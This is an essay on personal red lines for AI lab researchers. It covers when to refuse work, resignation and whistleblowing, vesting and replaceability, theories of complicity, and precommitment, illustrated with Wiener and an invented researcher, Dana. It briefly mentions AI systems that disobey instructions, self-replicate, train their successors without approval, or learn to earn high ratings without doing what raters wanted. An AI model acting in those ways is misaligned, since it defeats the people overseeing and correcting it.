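# Personal red lines for AI researchers: when to refuse work, and what to commit to in advance

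## What a personal red line is

A personal red line is an individual's advance decision to respond in a stated way if a stated act or event occurs. People in any occupation can draw one, but red lines are particularly relevant in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the people who build the most capable systems also think those systems could be catastrophic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Someone who holds that view and keeps the job has presumably thought about what would make them stop, and a red line makes that thought definite enough to act on.

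A personal red line needs a trigger, the act or event that counts as crossing it, and a response, which is what the person will then do. The person must also settle on both before the situation arises. "If my employer sells our model for mass surveillance, I will resign" is a red line if the speaker commits to it when no such sale is on the table. Deciding the same thing in the week of the sale is an ordinary decision, perhaps a good one, made under whatever pressure that week brings. A red line is hard if others could check whether its trigger has occurred, as with a signed contract. It is soft if the trigger depends on the person's own later judgement, for example that the employer now does more harm than good.

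The blogger Lovkush describes suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party that people in such jobs should state publicly what the company, its leaders or its AI systems would have to do to make them leave. Lovkush, who admits to a shaky memory of the conversation, says the researcher predicted that this would become a checkbox exercise, with people copying and pasting a standard statement that had no consequences. That objection is fair when a statement has a vague trigger or no response, but much weaker when it names a clear trigger and a response. Lovkush then proposed that the researcher post a public note every six months saying that they had reflected and decided to stay or leave. A regular review might catch dangers that nobody foresaw, but it is prompted by a date rather than an event, and it commits the writer to nothing beforehand.

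A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* separates yellow lines, at which a person would seriously consider changing course, from red lines, at which they have already committed to doing so. The commenter wants people to make both public. A precommitment is something a person does now that makes it harder to choose differently later. Publishing a line is one, because backing down in public is embarrassing. The commenter also suggests living well below a lab salary and keeping friends outside the lab, both of which make the line easier to keep.

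### An early case: Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew such a line in January 1947. He had done military research during the Second World War and developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. A research scientist at a large aircraft corporation later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for a project on controlled missiles. Wiener declined, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

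Wiener argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information can have the gravest consequences, so scientists could no longer follow the old custom of answering every serious enquirer. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving "unlimited powers" to the people they least trusted to use them. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, while protecting nobody at home. This last premise has held up worst, since armies now use guided missiles to shoot down other missiles. It shows that a sincerely held red line can rest on a mistaken forecast.

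Wiener withheld little, because the paper belonged to a government organisation and the correspondent was free to ask for it there. He conceded that he could "only protest pro forma". The letter's statement about future work is closer to a red line. Wiener wrote that he did not expect to publish anything that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He chose the trigger (work with that potential) and the response (keeping it back) before doing the work. The line is soft because Wiener alone would judge which work was dangerous and which militarists were irresponsible. He had apparently made a broader decision already, since The New York Review of Books reports that he resolved after the atomic bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry.

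Wiener told his correspondent that he was drawing other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves if they faced similar requests. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal "an honorable act" but "of limited utility", and added that Wiener recognised this limit himself.

### Preferences, codes, policies and treaties

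A personal red line is a decision, made in advance, to refuse work that meets a set condition, without weighing the reasons for doing it. A researcher who only has a preference against working on weapons might still agree to do so for a large enough raise or in response to an urgent enough appeal.

Unlike a personal red line, a professional code is written by members of a profession for everyone in it. It usually describes good conduct without telling individuals what to do when an employer demands the opposite. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes to a University of Cambridge course, judges a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians "necessary, but not sufficient". The course also has units on the threat of dismissal and on the question "What's your price?", which are situations where someone would need a personal red line.

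A company safety policy is a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs. Some of these rules closely resemble red lines. In its policy, for instance, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company writes the rule, judges whether it has complied and can change it. An employee's red line concerns what the employee will do, including if the company breaks or drops its rule.

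Campaigners use "red line" for limits they want governments to impose. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked states to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 in its press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (22 September 2025). It defines these limits as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include handing nuclear launch authority to AI systems and developing systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation, though the organisers endorse no particular list. They imagine a treaty, national regulators and an international body to verify compliance. More than 300 prominent people have signed, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Signers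 ask states to act, but do not commit themselves to refuse any work or leave their jobs.

The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without a treaty. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, with five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If governments had set and enforced such limits, researchers would have less need for personal red lines.

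Even then the two would follow different standards. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other contributors propose that a limit on AI systems should be clear and apply everywhere, and that breaking it should be an obvious and severe harm. A personal line also benefits from being clear, but it doesn't have to apply to everyone. A pacifist may refuse work that a colleague does in good conscience, and both can have thought carefully about it.

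### What a person can do when the line is crossed

The possible responses, in rough order of severity, are these:

1. Internal objection: the researcher tells a manager, a safety team or the board that the act is wrong, and carries on working.
2. Refusal: the researcher declines a particular task for moral reasons and remains in the job.
3. Transfer: the researcher moves to another team to get away from the work altogether.
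4. Quiet resignation: the researcher leaves without giving the moral reason in public.
5. Public resignation: the researcher leaves and states the moral reason openly.
6. Whistleblowing to an authority: a present or former insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to a regulator or other official who may be able to act on it.
7. Disclosure to the press: the insider gives the information to journalists, and loses control over what they do with it.

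The order reflects how hard each step is to take back and how strongly an employer is likely to react. People do not always follow it, and an insider can go to a regulator without resigning. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two team leaders who still worked there, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Their step falls between an internal objection and a resignation.

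A more severe response does not necessarily achieve more. A commenter on the forum post *What if AI safety employees unionised* compares resigning to a nuclear bomb, because people who resign lose all their bargaining power with the employer they wanted to influence.

### What people draw lines about

Many lines concern how the product is used, especially for weapons and surveillance. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their own firms to uphold the same limits, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A signer could turn this appeal into a personal red line by adding, "If we take that contract without those limits, I will not work on it."

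A model might also do harm that no customer intended. Coxon resigned over this kind of danger, writing that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and improves itself. Nolan does not mention any line that Coxon had drawn beforehand, so the case illustrates the worry but not the advance decision. A red line about this danger might be "if we let a model train its successor without human approval, I leave."

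A researcher may be content with the product and its safety but still object to the employer's conduct. The standard example is misleading the public: "If the company announces that a model passed a test I know it failed, I will go to the regulator." Insiders matter most in these cases because journalists can sometimes find a weapons contract but can seldom compare a press statement with an unpublished test result.

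Wiener's pledge was a line about the content of his own work. A biologist at an AI company today might similarly resolve never to write training material on making viruses spread more easily, whatever colleagues do. This is probably the easiest sort of line to apply, because the person always knows what they are being asked to write. It may also have the least effect, if the company gives the task to somebody else.

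The World Economic Forum's article by Russell and others sorts limits on AI into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, which correspond to the uses of the product and the dangers of the model. It doesn't cover an employer's dishonesty or the content of one person's work. Those subjects arise when people ask what they are themselves part of. Philosophers discuss that question as one of complicity, meaning moral responsibility for other people's wrongdoing that one knowingly contributes to.

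### The job and its terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Despite the name, these are large businesses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust generally has the power to elect most of the directors. On other matters that go to stockholders, a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes. Employees will get a special class of stock that lets them vote only on certain questions. A researcher there who opposes a decision cannot expect to outvote anyone, but can refuse to work on it.

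Withholding labor is expensive for researchers because much of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become their own, over several years. The law firm DLA Piper and *Vesting*, a guide by the equity-software company Carta, both describe a common four-year schedule with a one-year "cliff": a quarter of the shares vests on the first anniversary, and the rest over the next three years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares, so someone who leaves in the eleventh month gets none. DLA Piper says the purpose is to encourage employees to stay longer and work harder.

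OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the initial wait before any stock vests, from twelve months to six in April 2025. In December it told staff that it would end the wait entirely, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). A new hire who quits on principle in the fifth month therefore no longer loses all their stock. For longer-serving employees, unvested stock is still a strong reason to stay. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which cites the same newspaper. Another commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up unvested stock options.

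Employees also commonly sign confidentiality agreements, promising not to disclose the company's non-public information, often even after they leave. A researcher who resigns can usually say so and give a general reason, but showing anyone the test result behind the decision may breach the contract. A severance agreement, which sets the terms of a departure, can add restrictions. Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026) quotes US senator Chuck Grassley, who said that restrictive agreements of both kinds have "a chilling effect" on current and former employees who want to make whistleblower disclosures.

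A lab can also rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A CNN report reposted in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Currier, 2026) called the new policy a nonbinding framework.

### Dana's line

Dana, an invented researcher, has worked at a frontier lab for two years. Dana's shares vest over four years, so resigning now would mean giving up half of them. Dana's work visa also depends on the job, so resigning would put the right to stay in the country at risk, along with the salary.

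Some months before the next big release, Dana writes down one sentence: "If we release a model that failed our own safety test, I leave." The trigger is the release of a model that failed the test, the response is resignation, and no such release is expected yet. The line mainly concerns the model's dangers and partly the employer's conduct. It is a hard line because a colleague with access to the results could check whether the model failed and whether it was released.

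Dana's red line leaves some things open. "I leave" could mean a quiet resignation or a public one. The lab also controls the test, so managers could lower the pass mark a week before the release to let the model pass, and Dana would have to decide whether that pass counts. Dana does not expect resigning to stop the release, because the rest of the team could finish the work.

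## Whether it matters that someone else would do the work

If the release will go ahead anyway, it is hard to see why Dana should give up so much to leave. The argument for refusing starts from what Dana would be part of by staying. It has three premises:

1. The work contributes to grave harm, or to a serious risk of it.
2. Knowingly contributing to grave harm is wrong unless something justifies it.
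3. Nothing justifies it well enough in this case.

If all three are true, doing the work is wrong. People who stay at frontier labs can reject any of them.

The simplest way to reject the first premise is to deny that advanced AI is unusually dangerous. A researcher who expects it to be about as risky as other useful inventions has no reason to draw a red line on these grounds. Others accept the danger but think their own contribution to it is too small to matter.

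A researcher can reject the second premise by arguing that whoever does the harm is responsible for it, such as the customer who misuses the model or the executive who releases it. A researcher might also hold that only outcomes matter, so contributing to a harm is wrong only if the contribution makes the outcome worse.

Someone who accepts both premises can still try to justify doing the work by citing the technology's benefits, the good they can do in the job, or a family to support. People usually use the replaceability argument, that refusing makes no difference because someone else will do the work, as this kind of justification. They can also use it to dispute the first premise, since a person whose absence would change nothing may seem not to have contributed.

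### The replaceability argument

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses a scientist who defends working on chemical weapons by saying "someone else will do it." Glover points out that this excuse alone would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, because somebody else will always take the job.

A better version of the argument compares the researcher with their replacement. The lab will fill the post within months. The replacement will be nearly as good at making models more capable, and will probably worry less about the danger, since the people who refuse are the most worried. Refusing therefore makes the world no safer and perhaps slightly more dangerous. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post urging lab employees to quit, makes this argument for staying, despite putting the chance that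 AI kills everyone above 50 percent.

Bernard Williams described a chemist with the same problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague knows that if George declines, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good that results, must apparently tell George to take the job.

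Williams expected many readers to doubt that answer. He thought utilitarians reach it by ignoring the special responsibility people have for their own acts but not for other people's. Critics call a refusal like George's squeamish and self-indulgent. Williams replied that this charge adds nothing to the utilitarian argument, because George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and only someone who already accepts utilitarianism would treat it as just an unpleasant feeling.

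The case shows that the prospect of a worse replacement doesn't settle the question for anyone who accepts this special responsibility, but it does not prove that George should decline. Williams also conceded that such examples arbitrarily restrict the alternatives. George has one offer and a family in trouble, whereas most AI researchers could find other well-paid work.

Glover separated the excuse that one's act makes very little difference from the excuse that it makes none. He answered the first with a story in which 100 armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts about doing it again, until one notices that every bowl holds 100 beans and that nobody would miss just one. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each still leaves with 100 beans and the villagers still go hungry, though no bandit has noticeably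 harmed any one of them.

Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. If a hundred bandits each take a hundredth of every lunch in a village of a hundred people, each has in effect stolen one lunch. This is a good answer to a researcher who claims to be too small a part of a large company to matter, but it doesn't address replacement. Suppose a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to take the place of anyone who drops out. Then a bandit who goes home saves the villagers no food.

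It also matters whether the harm comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing, as in an election, where a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins. AI work involves both kinds, since research brings a dangerous system gradually closer, while a particular model is either released or not.

People often respond to the weapons scientist by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover thought this question rarely helped. With all the relevant facts included, it becomes "What if every qualified scientist took the job whenever another would otherwise take it?", and the answer is still that nothing would change.

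Glover gave more weight to side effects. A scientist who declines the job can do useful research instead, whereas the rival who takes it would probably not have chosen other work for its usefulness. Declining on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and a person who campaigns against the work while doing it looks like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible must keep up a lie, and the habit of lying may spread. Glover thought these were normally very good reasons to decline even when a replacement was certain, though he admitted that they could fall short for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

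Glover was less sympathetic than Williams to the wish to keep one's hands clean, because others may suffer for it. He also warned against confusing judgements of people with judgements of acts. One can admire the character of a researcher who quits, or of one who stays, and still think the decision mistaken.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argued that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before, since an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such imperceptible effects but found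 Parfit's main arguments highly questionable.

Parfit's case of two gunmen is closer to replaceability. Both shoot the same person, and either bullet alone would have killed, so neither shot makes a difference given the other. Yet both gunmen act wrongly. But both fire, whereas a replacement the lab never calls does nothing, so it is not obvious that the same principle applies.

In another of Parfit's cases, replacement matters a great deal. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. If one of the four goes elsewhere to save ten lives, a fifth person will take their place. Parfit says the replaceable rescuer should go. People who use the replaceability argument to defend harmful jobs should apply it to helpful ones too. If another safety researcher would do Dana's job equally well, Dana achieves little by staying in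 it.

### Two accounts of complicity

Philosophers disagree about whether someone must make a difference to be complicit. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved thousands of airmen, none of whom individually affected the outcome. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that an airman still owes regret and self-scrutiny, and that there would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care because his own plane had made no difference. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz similarly argues that help which could have contributed to a crime may be enough to make someone an accomplice, even if it did not contribute.

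Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They define it, in a 2017 précis, *On complicity and compromise*, as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives this as a formula:

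blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person bears no responsibility if they were coerced or could not have known what they were contributing to. A contribution is greater if it is essential, close to the harm and hard to reverse. A backup assassin who never needs to fire has still made a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin might have missed. By the same reasoning, a replaceable researcher contributes less than an irreplaceable one, but more than nothing. *An ethical defense of safer supply* treats someone who sells a gun to a murderer as complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere.

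Suppose Dana's lab releases the model that failed its safety test. The table applies the formula to three employees, using invented scores and a badness of 10 for the release.

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the model and wants it released | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tested the model, reported the failure and objected | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
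| Maintains the servers and could have learned of the failure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The safety researcher's score is low here because of what this particular researcher did. A safety researcher who wrote a reassuring summary of the same failed test so that managers could go ahead might score as high as the person who trained the model. The server maintainer's score would fall to zero if the company had hidden the failure so well that nobody outside the team could have found out.

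Kutz's account distinguishes less sharply between the three. The person who trained the model plainly took part in a joint effort to build and release it. The safety researcher did too, if they saw the testing as their part in releasing the model, even though they hoped to make it safer. The maintainer is the hardest case, because someone can keep a company's computers running without intending anything about a particular model. Lawson (2013) argues in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* for expanding Kutz's principle. A version that covered everyone who knowingly takes part would include a maintainer who had heard about the test.

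Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the lesser evil and still be a wrong, for example when aid workers supply a warlord because people would otherwise starve. Many worried lab employees are in roughly this position. They can accept the first two premises, reject the third and still feel uneasy about the job.

### How much one departure changes

The effect of a departure depends mostly on the replacement. Suppose Dana is one of 100 equally productive researchers on a project that would take 20 months, or 2,000 researcher-months. Dana leaves on the first day, and the lab takes three months to find a replacement, who works 95 percent as fast. The project loses 3 researcher-months while the post is empty and 0.85 over the following 17 months, a total of 3.85. The team makes that up in 0.0385 months, so the project finishes a little over a day late. If the lab never replaced Dana,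 it would finish six days late.

If Dana is hard to replace, the delay is much longer. Suppose Dana does a tenth of the whole team's work, and the lab needs six months to find a replacement who does half as much. The team loses 60 researcher-months of work before the replacement arrives and 70 afterwards. With the replacement, it works at 95 percent of its original rate and finishes about six weeks late.

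A less careful replacement can matter more than either delay. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a catastrophic flaw. Dana would catch the flaw 60 percent of the time, and the replacement would catch it 50 percent of the time. Dana's departure therefore raises the chance of a missed flaw from 4 percent to 5 percent. To make up for this, the delay would have to lower the risk by a percentage point. One day would almost certainly not do that, and six weeks probably wouldn't either.

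These figures favour staying only if the lab acts on what Dana finds. If managers release models that fail their tests, Dana's greater care protects nobody, and only the delay is left to count. Such a release triggers Dana's red line, so the argument that a less careful person would take over is weakest when the line requires Dana to leave.

The arithmetic also leaves out Dana's next job. In the first example, the lab loses fewer than four researcher-months, while Dana gains 20 months to spend on something else. Not all of those 20 months are a net gain, because someone else might have filled Dana's new job too.

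### Joining a lab one thinks dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try with today's knowledge.

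Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is partly that a lab which takes the danger seriously can do safety research on the most capable models, show the public alarming behaviour in them, set standards for the industry and support regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race between labs, and he feels worse about a world without the company. His argument is a version of the common claim that a careful lab in front is better than a careless one.

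In the other part, about his own work, Carlsmith argues that a job can do good even at an organisation that does harm overall, though he accepts that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing. He acknowledges that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions for Claude won't help much. He also acknowledges that imagining the world without Anthropic can mislead, because its staff would be doing something else. And he distrusts any argument that relies on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

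Opponents of lab work reply that the most reckless company sets the pace and that commercial pressure makes careful companies less careful. This is a serious objection to the claim that it helps to have a careful lab in front. A lead helps safety if the lab will use it to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but a lab that would never give up its lead just gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

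Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that if he were running an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would want to know whether a pause would persuade governments or rivals to act. This applies the replaceability argument to a company instead of a researcher.

One critic of the argument for individuals would not want humanity's future to depend on a worried engineer "not being too good" at the job. Another says the fair comparison is between changing a lab from inside and spending the same effort opposing it from outside. Defenders answer that each worried person who leaves makes the lab's culture a little less cautious, and that the effect would grow if many left. Neither side has measured these effects, and the answer surely varies with the person's job and alternatives.

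The argument for staying is also convenient for people with large shareholdings. A commenter asked Carlsmith why someone who might judge against further training should stand to lose huge sums by doing so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly for donations and partly for his own security and family, and to keep the question under review. An Anthropic employee said the value of their shares had almost no effect on the positions they took at work. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The conflict of interest is a reason to have someone without shares check the argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

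### Whether safety work speeds up AI

The case for a safety job at a lab is weaker if the work also makes models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers presented it as a contribution to safety, and it turned out to be a breakthrough in building marketable chatbots. Critics expect other safety work to advance capabilities too. Developers can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target, and a better understanding of how models work could make them cheaper to train.

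Defenders say this overlap is unavoidable because safety methods depend on the details of real systems. They argue that anyone determined never to advance capabilities will therefore have no influence on safety either. One critic accepted this but concluded that the world should slow down both kinds of work and use the time to build other defences. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a general slowdown is achievable. Safety work that speeds up the race isn't worth doing if a slowdown is possible, but otherwise refusing such work means that less cautious people design the safety methods.

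Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too purist on this point, though he allows that both sides have arguments. A person can also refuse some safety work without refusing all of it. For example, an OpenAI researcher described a pledge that would have ruled out working directly on making RLHF better. The researcher had never done such work at the company despite many opportunities, and had instead studied how RLHF fails when a model learns to earn high ratings without doing what the raters wanted. That research might still help improve products, but less directly.

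### When the harm is only a probability

Most catastrophes that worry AI researchers may never happen, and one person's effect on their likelihood is tiny. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore small chances when very many people are at risk. In his view, it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. The engineer's expected toll is one death (a million deaths multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance). By the same reasoning, work that adds one in a million to the chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths.

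But a safety researcher who lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Small probabilities therefore raise the stakes of both refusing and staying, but they don't determine which is right. A researcher may also be unable to tell whether their own work raises or lowers the danger.

Large expected benefits make the third premise harder to defend, since faster medical research alone could save many lives. But a slowdown might only delay those benefits. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year later meant that six million people died whom its medicines would have saved. Waiting would still save more people than it killed if the extra year of safety research cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, which is six million divided by eight billion. Someone who thinks the total risk is above 10 percent could easily believe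 that it would. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, probably even for people who care only about themselves. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise build it.

A risk can be a good bet for humanity as a whole and still wrong the people exposed to it. Carlsmith says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. A defender could answer that engineers who build nuclear reactors also put strangers at risk without asking each of them. But those engineers usually work under limits that a public authority has set and can enforce, so the comparison is much less reassuring when the company sets its own limits.

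## Reasons for and against deciding in advance

Dana could wait until the lab releases a failed model and then weigh the danger, the likely replacement and the lost shares. Drawing a red line means weighing them now and not again on the day. Since Dana will know more by then, deciding now makes sense only if Dana's judgement is likely to get worse in the meantime, or if the line itself changes what the lab does.

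### Resolution, precommitment and promise

Someone who says "I am committed to leaving" may have made a resolution, a precommitment or a promise, and these work differently.

The philosopher Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Dropping an ordinary intention, such as a plan to eat at a certain restaurant, is at worst fickle, but unreasonably dropping a resolution because of the very desire it was meant to resist is weak-willed. Dropping a resolution can be reasonable. For example, someone who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water should drink if they become desperately thirsty. A resolution only gives the person a settled answer that they do not have to argue out again, and leaves every option open with no added penalty.

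Holton thought people keep resolutions through willpower, which tires like a muscle. He relied on experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle. Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, later tested the idea in 36 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. But the claim that resolutions work by keeping a question closed doesn't depend on whether willpower tires.

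A precommitment changes a person's later options or the consequences of choosing them. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster lists the ways people do this: they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. Dana could decline new share grants, publish the line, agree with a friend to wait two weeks before accepting any offer to stay, or stop checking the share price. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), Elster also separates strategic precommitment, aimed at other people, from the non-strategic kind, aimed at oneself. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that giving something up to bind oneself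 may be needlessly roundabout if resolve would be enough. That is true for people who can rely on their resolve, but they may not know whether they can until it is tested.

Unlike a resolution, a promise gives somebody else a claim, so you cannot release yourself from it. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, points out that if you have promised to pick up a friend, you can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even if reading comes to look like the better choice. Bagchi's other example is an employee who has agreed not to disparage their employer, and so may not share views they later come to hold deeply. Many lab researchers have therefore already made one advance commitment, to their company, when they knew less about it than they do now.

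### How judgement shifts

Temptation changes what people believe as well as what they want. Holton argues in *We don't torture* (2017) that someone who has given up chocolate and is then offered some will start to think it will taste better than expected, or that the reasons for abstaining are weak on this occasion. Almost every rule has exceptions, so a clever person can usually find one. A resolution protects a person's earlier reasoning from how they would reason while tempted.

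Holton's main case is the Bush administration's use of torture. The United States had fought two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam without making torture official policy. In 2002 officials reopened the question, and government lawyers then decided that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Holton says this definition had no precedent in American or international law. Two retired Marine generals, Charles Krulak and Joseph Hoar, wrote that an exception meant for the toughest cases spread until every prisoner seemed to have information that could stop a ticking bomb.

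Holton chose the most charitable explanation, that these officials deceived themselves, and admitted that there is little empirical evidence on moral temptation. The case is still uncomfortable for AI researchers, because on this account the officials wanted to protect the public, not enrich themselves. A researcher who stays at a lab to make it safer also has a good motive, and may be no less likely to find an exception.

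Researchers also face the ordinary temptations of pay and friendship, since resigning may mean forfeiting shares and leaving friends to finish the work. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster includes procrastination among the temptations people bind themselves against. Shares that vest every quarter give a researcher a new reason to delay every three months. Holton describes a smoker with the same problem, because no single cigarette does much harm and it is always possible to smoke this one and still give up soon. Resolving to quit by a set date helps, even if the date is arbitrary, because the next cigarette after that date breaks the resolution.

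Stopping is even harder when the conduct itself worsens gradually. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, after a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they came to accept a little more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and found that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules.

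A red line set before the first launch, such as "if hot gas damages a seal, we stop flying until we have fixed it," would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight, in 1981. It would have prevented the Challenger disaster, but it would also have delayed 22 missions that landed safely. In any one of those years, the record of safe landings would have supported the people who wanted to keep flying.

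The psychologist Albert Bandura explained how individuals go along with such changes in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He argued that people seldom give up their moral standards but stop applying them, by giving the act a milder name, comparing it with something worse, playing down its effects, or placing the responsibility on a superior or a group. At Dana's lab, the failed test might be called an "open item", a rival's model might have done worse, and a committee will have approved the release. Dana could believe all of this and still sincerely think that releasing dangerous models is wrong. A trigger written in advance helps because Dana can check what is now called an "open item" against the trigger's original wording.

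### Deterring the employer

A red line can also prevent the event it describes. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. If an army burns the bridge behind it, an enemy that sees the fire knows the army can't retreat and will have to fight. Such a commitment deters the other side only if they know about it and believe it.

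If managers know that Dana will resign over a failed test, and they badly want to keep Dana, they may delay the release. Dana then keeps both the job and the shares. This is the best result a red line can have, though outsiders would probably never hear of it. Researchers have little leverage if they are easily replaced and leaving would delay the project by only a day, but they have more if it would cause a six-week delay.

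Announcing a line can also backfire. Managers learn exactly how far they can go without losing Dana, and they gain a reason to keep Dana out of the meeting where the test results appear. A private line avoids these risks but protects only against Dana's own rationalisations.

### Lines in the wrong place

People who decide early can't use what they would have learned by waiting. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text, then released it that November. If a researcher had vowed at the start of that year to resign over any public model that could write a convincing fake news story, they would soon have had to leave over a system that now looks harmless.

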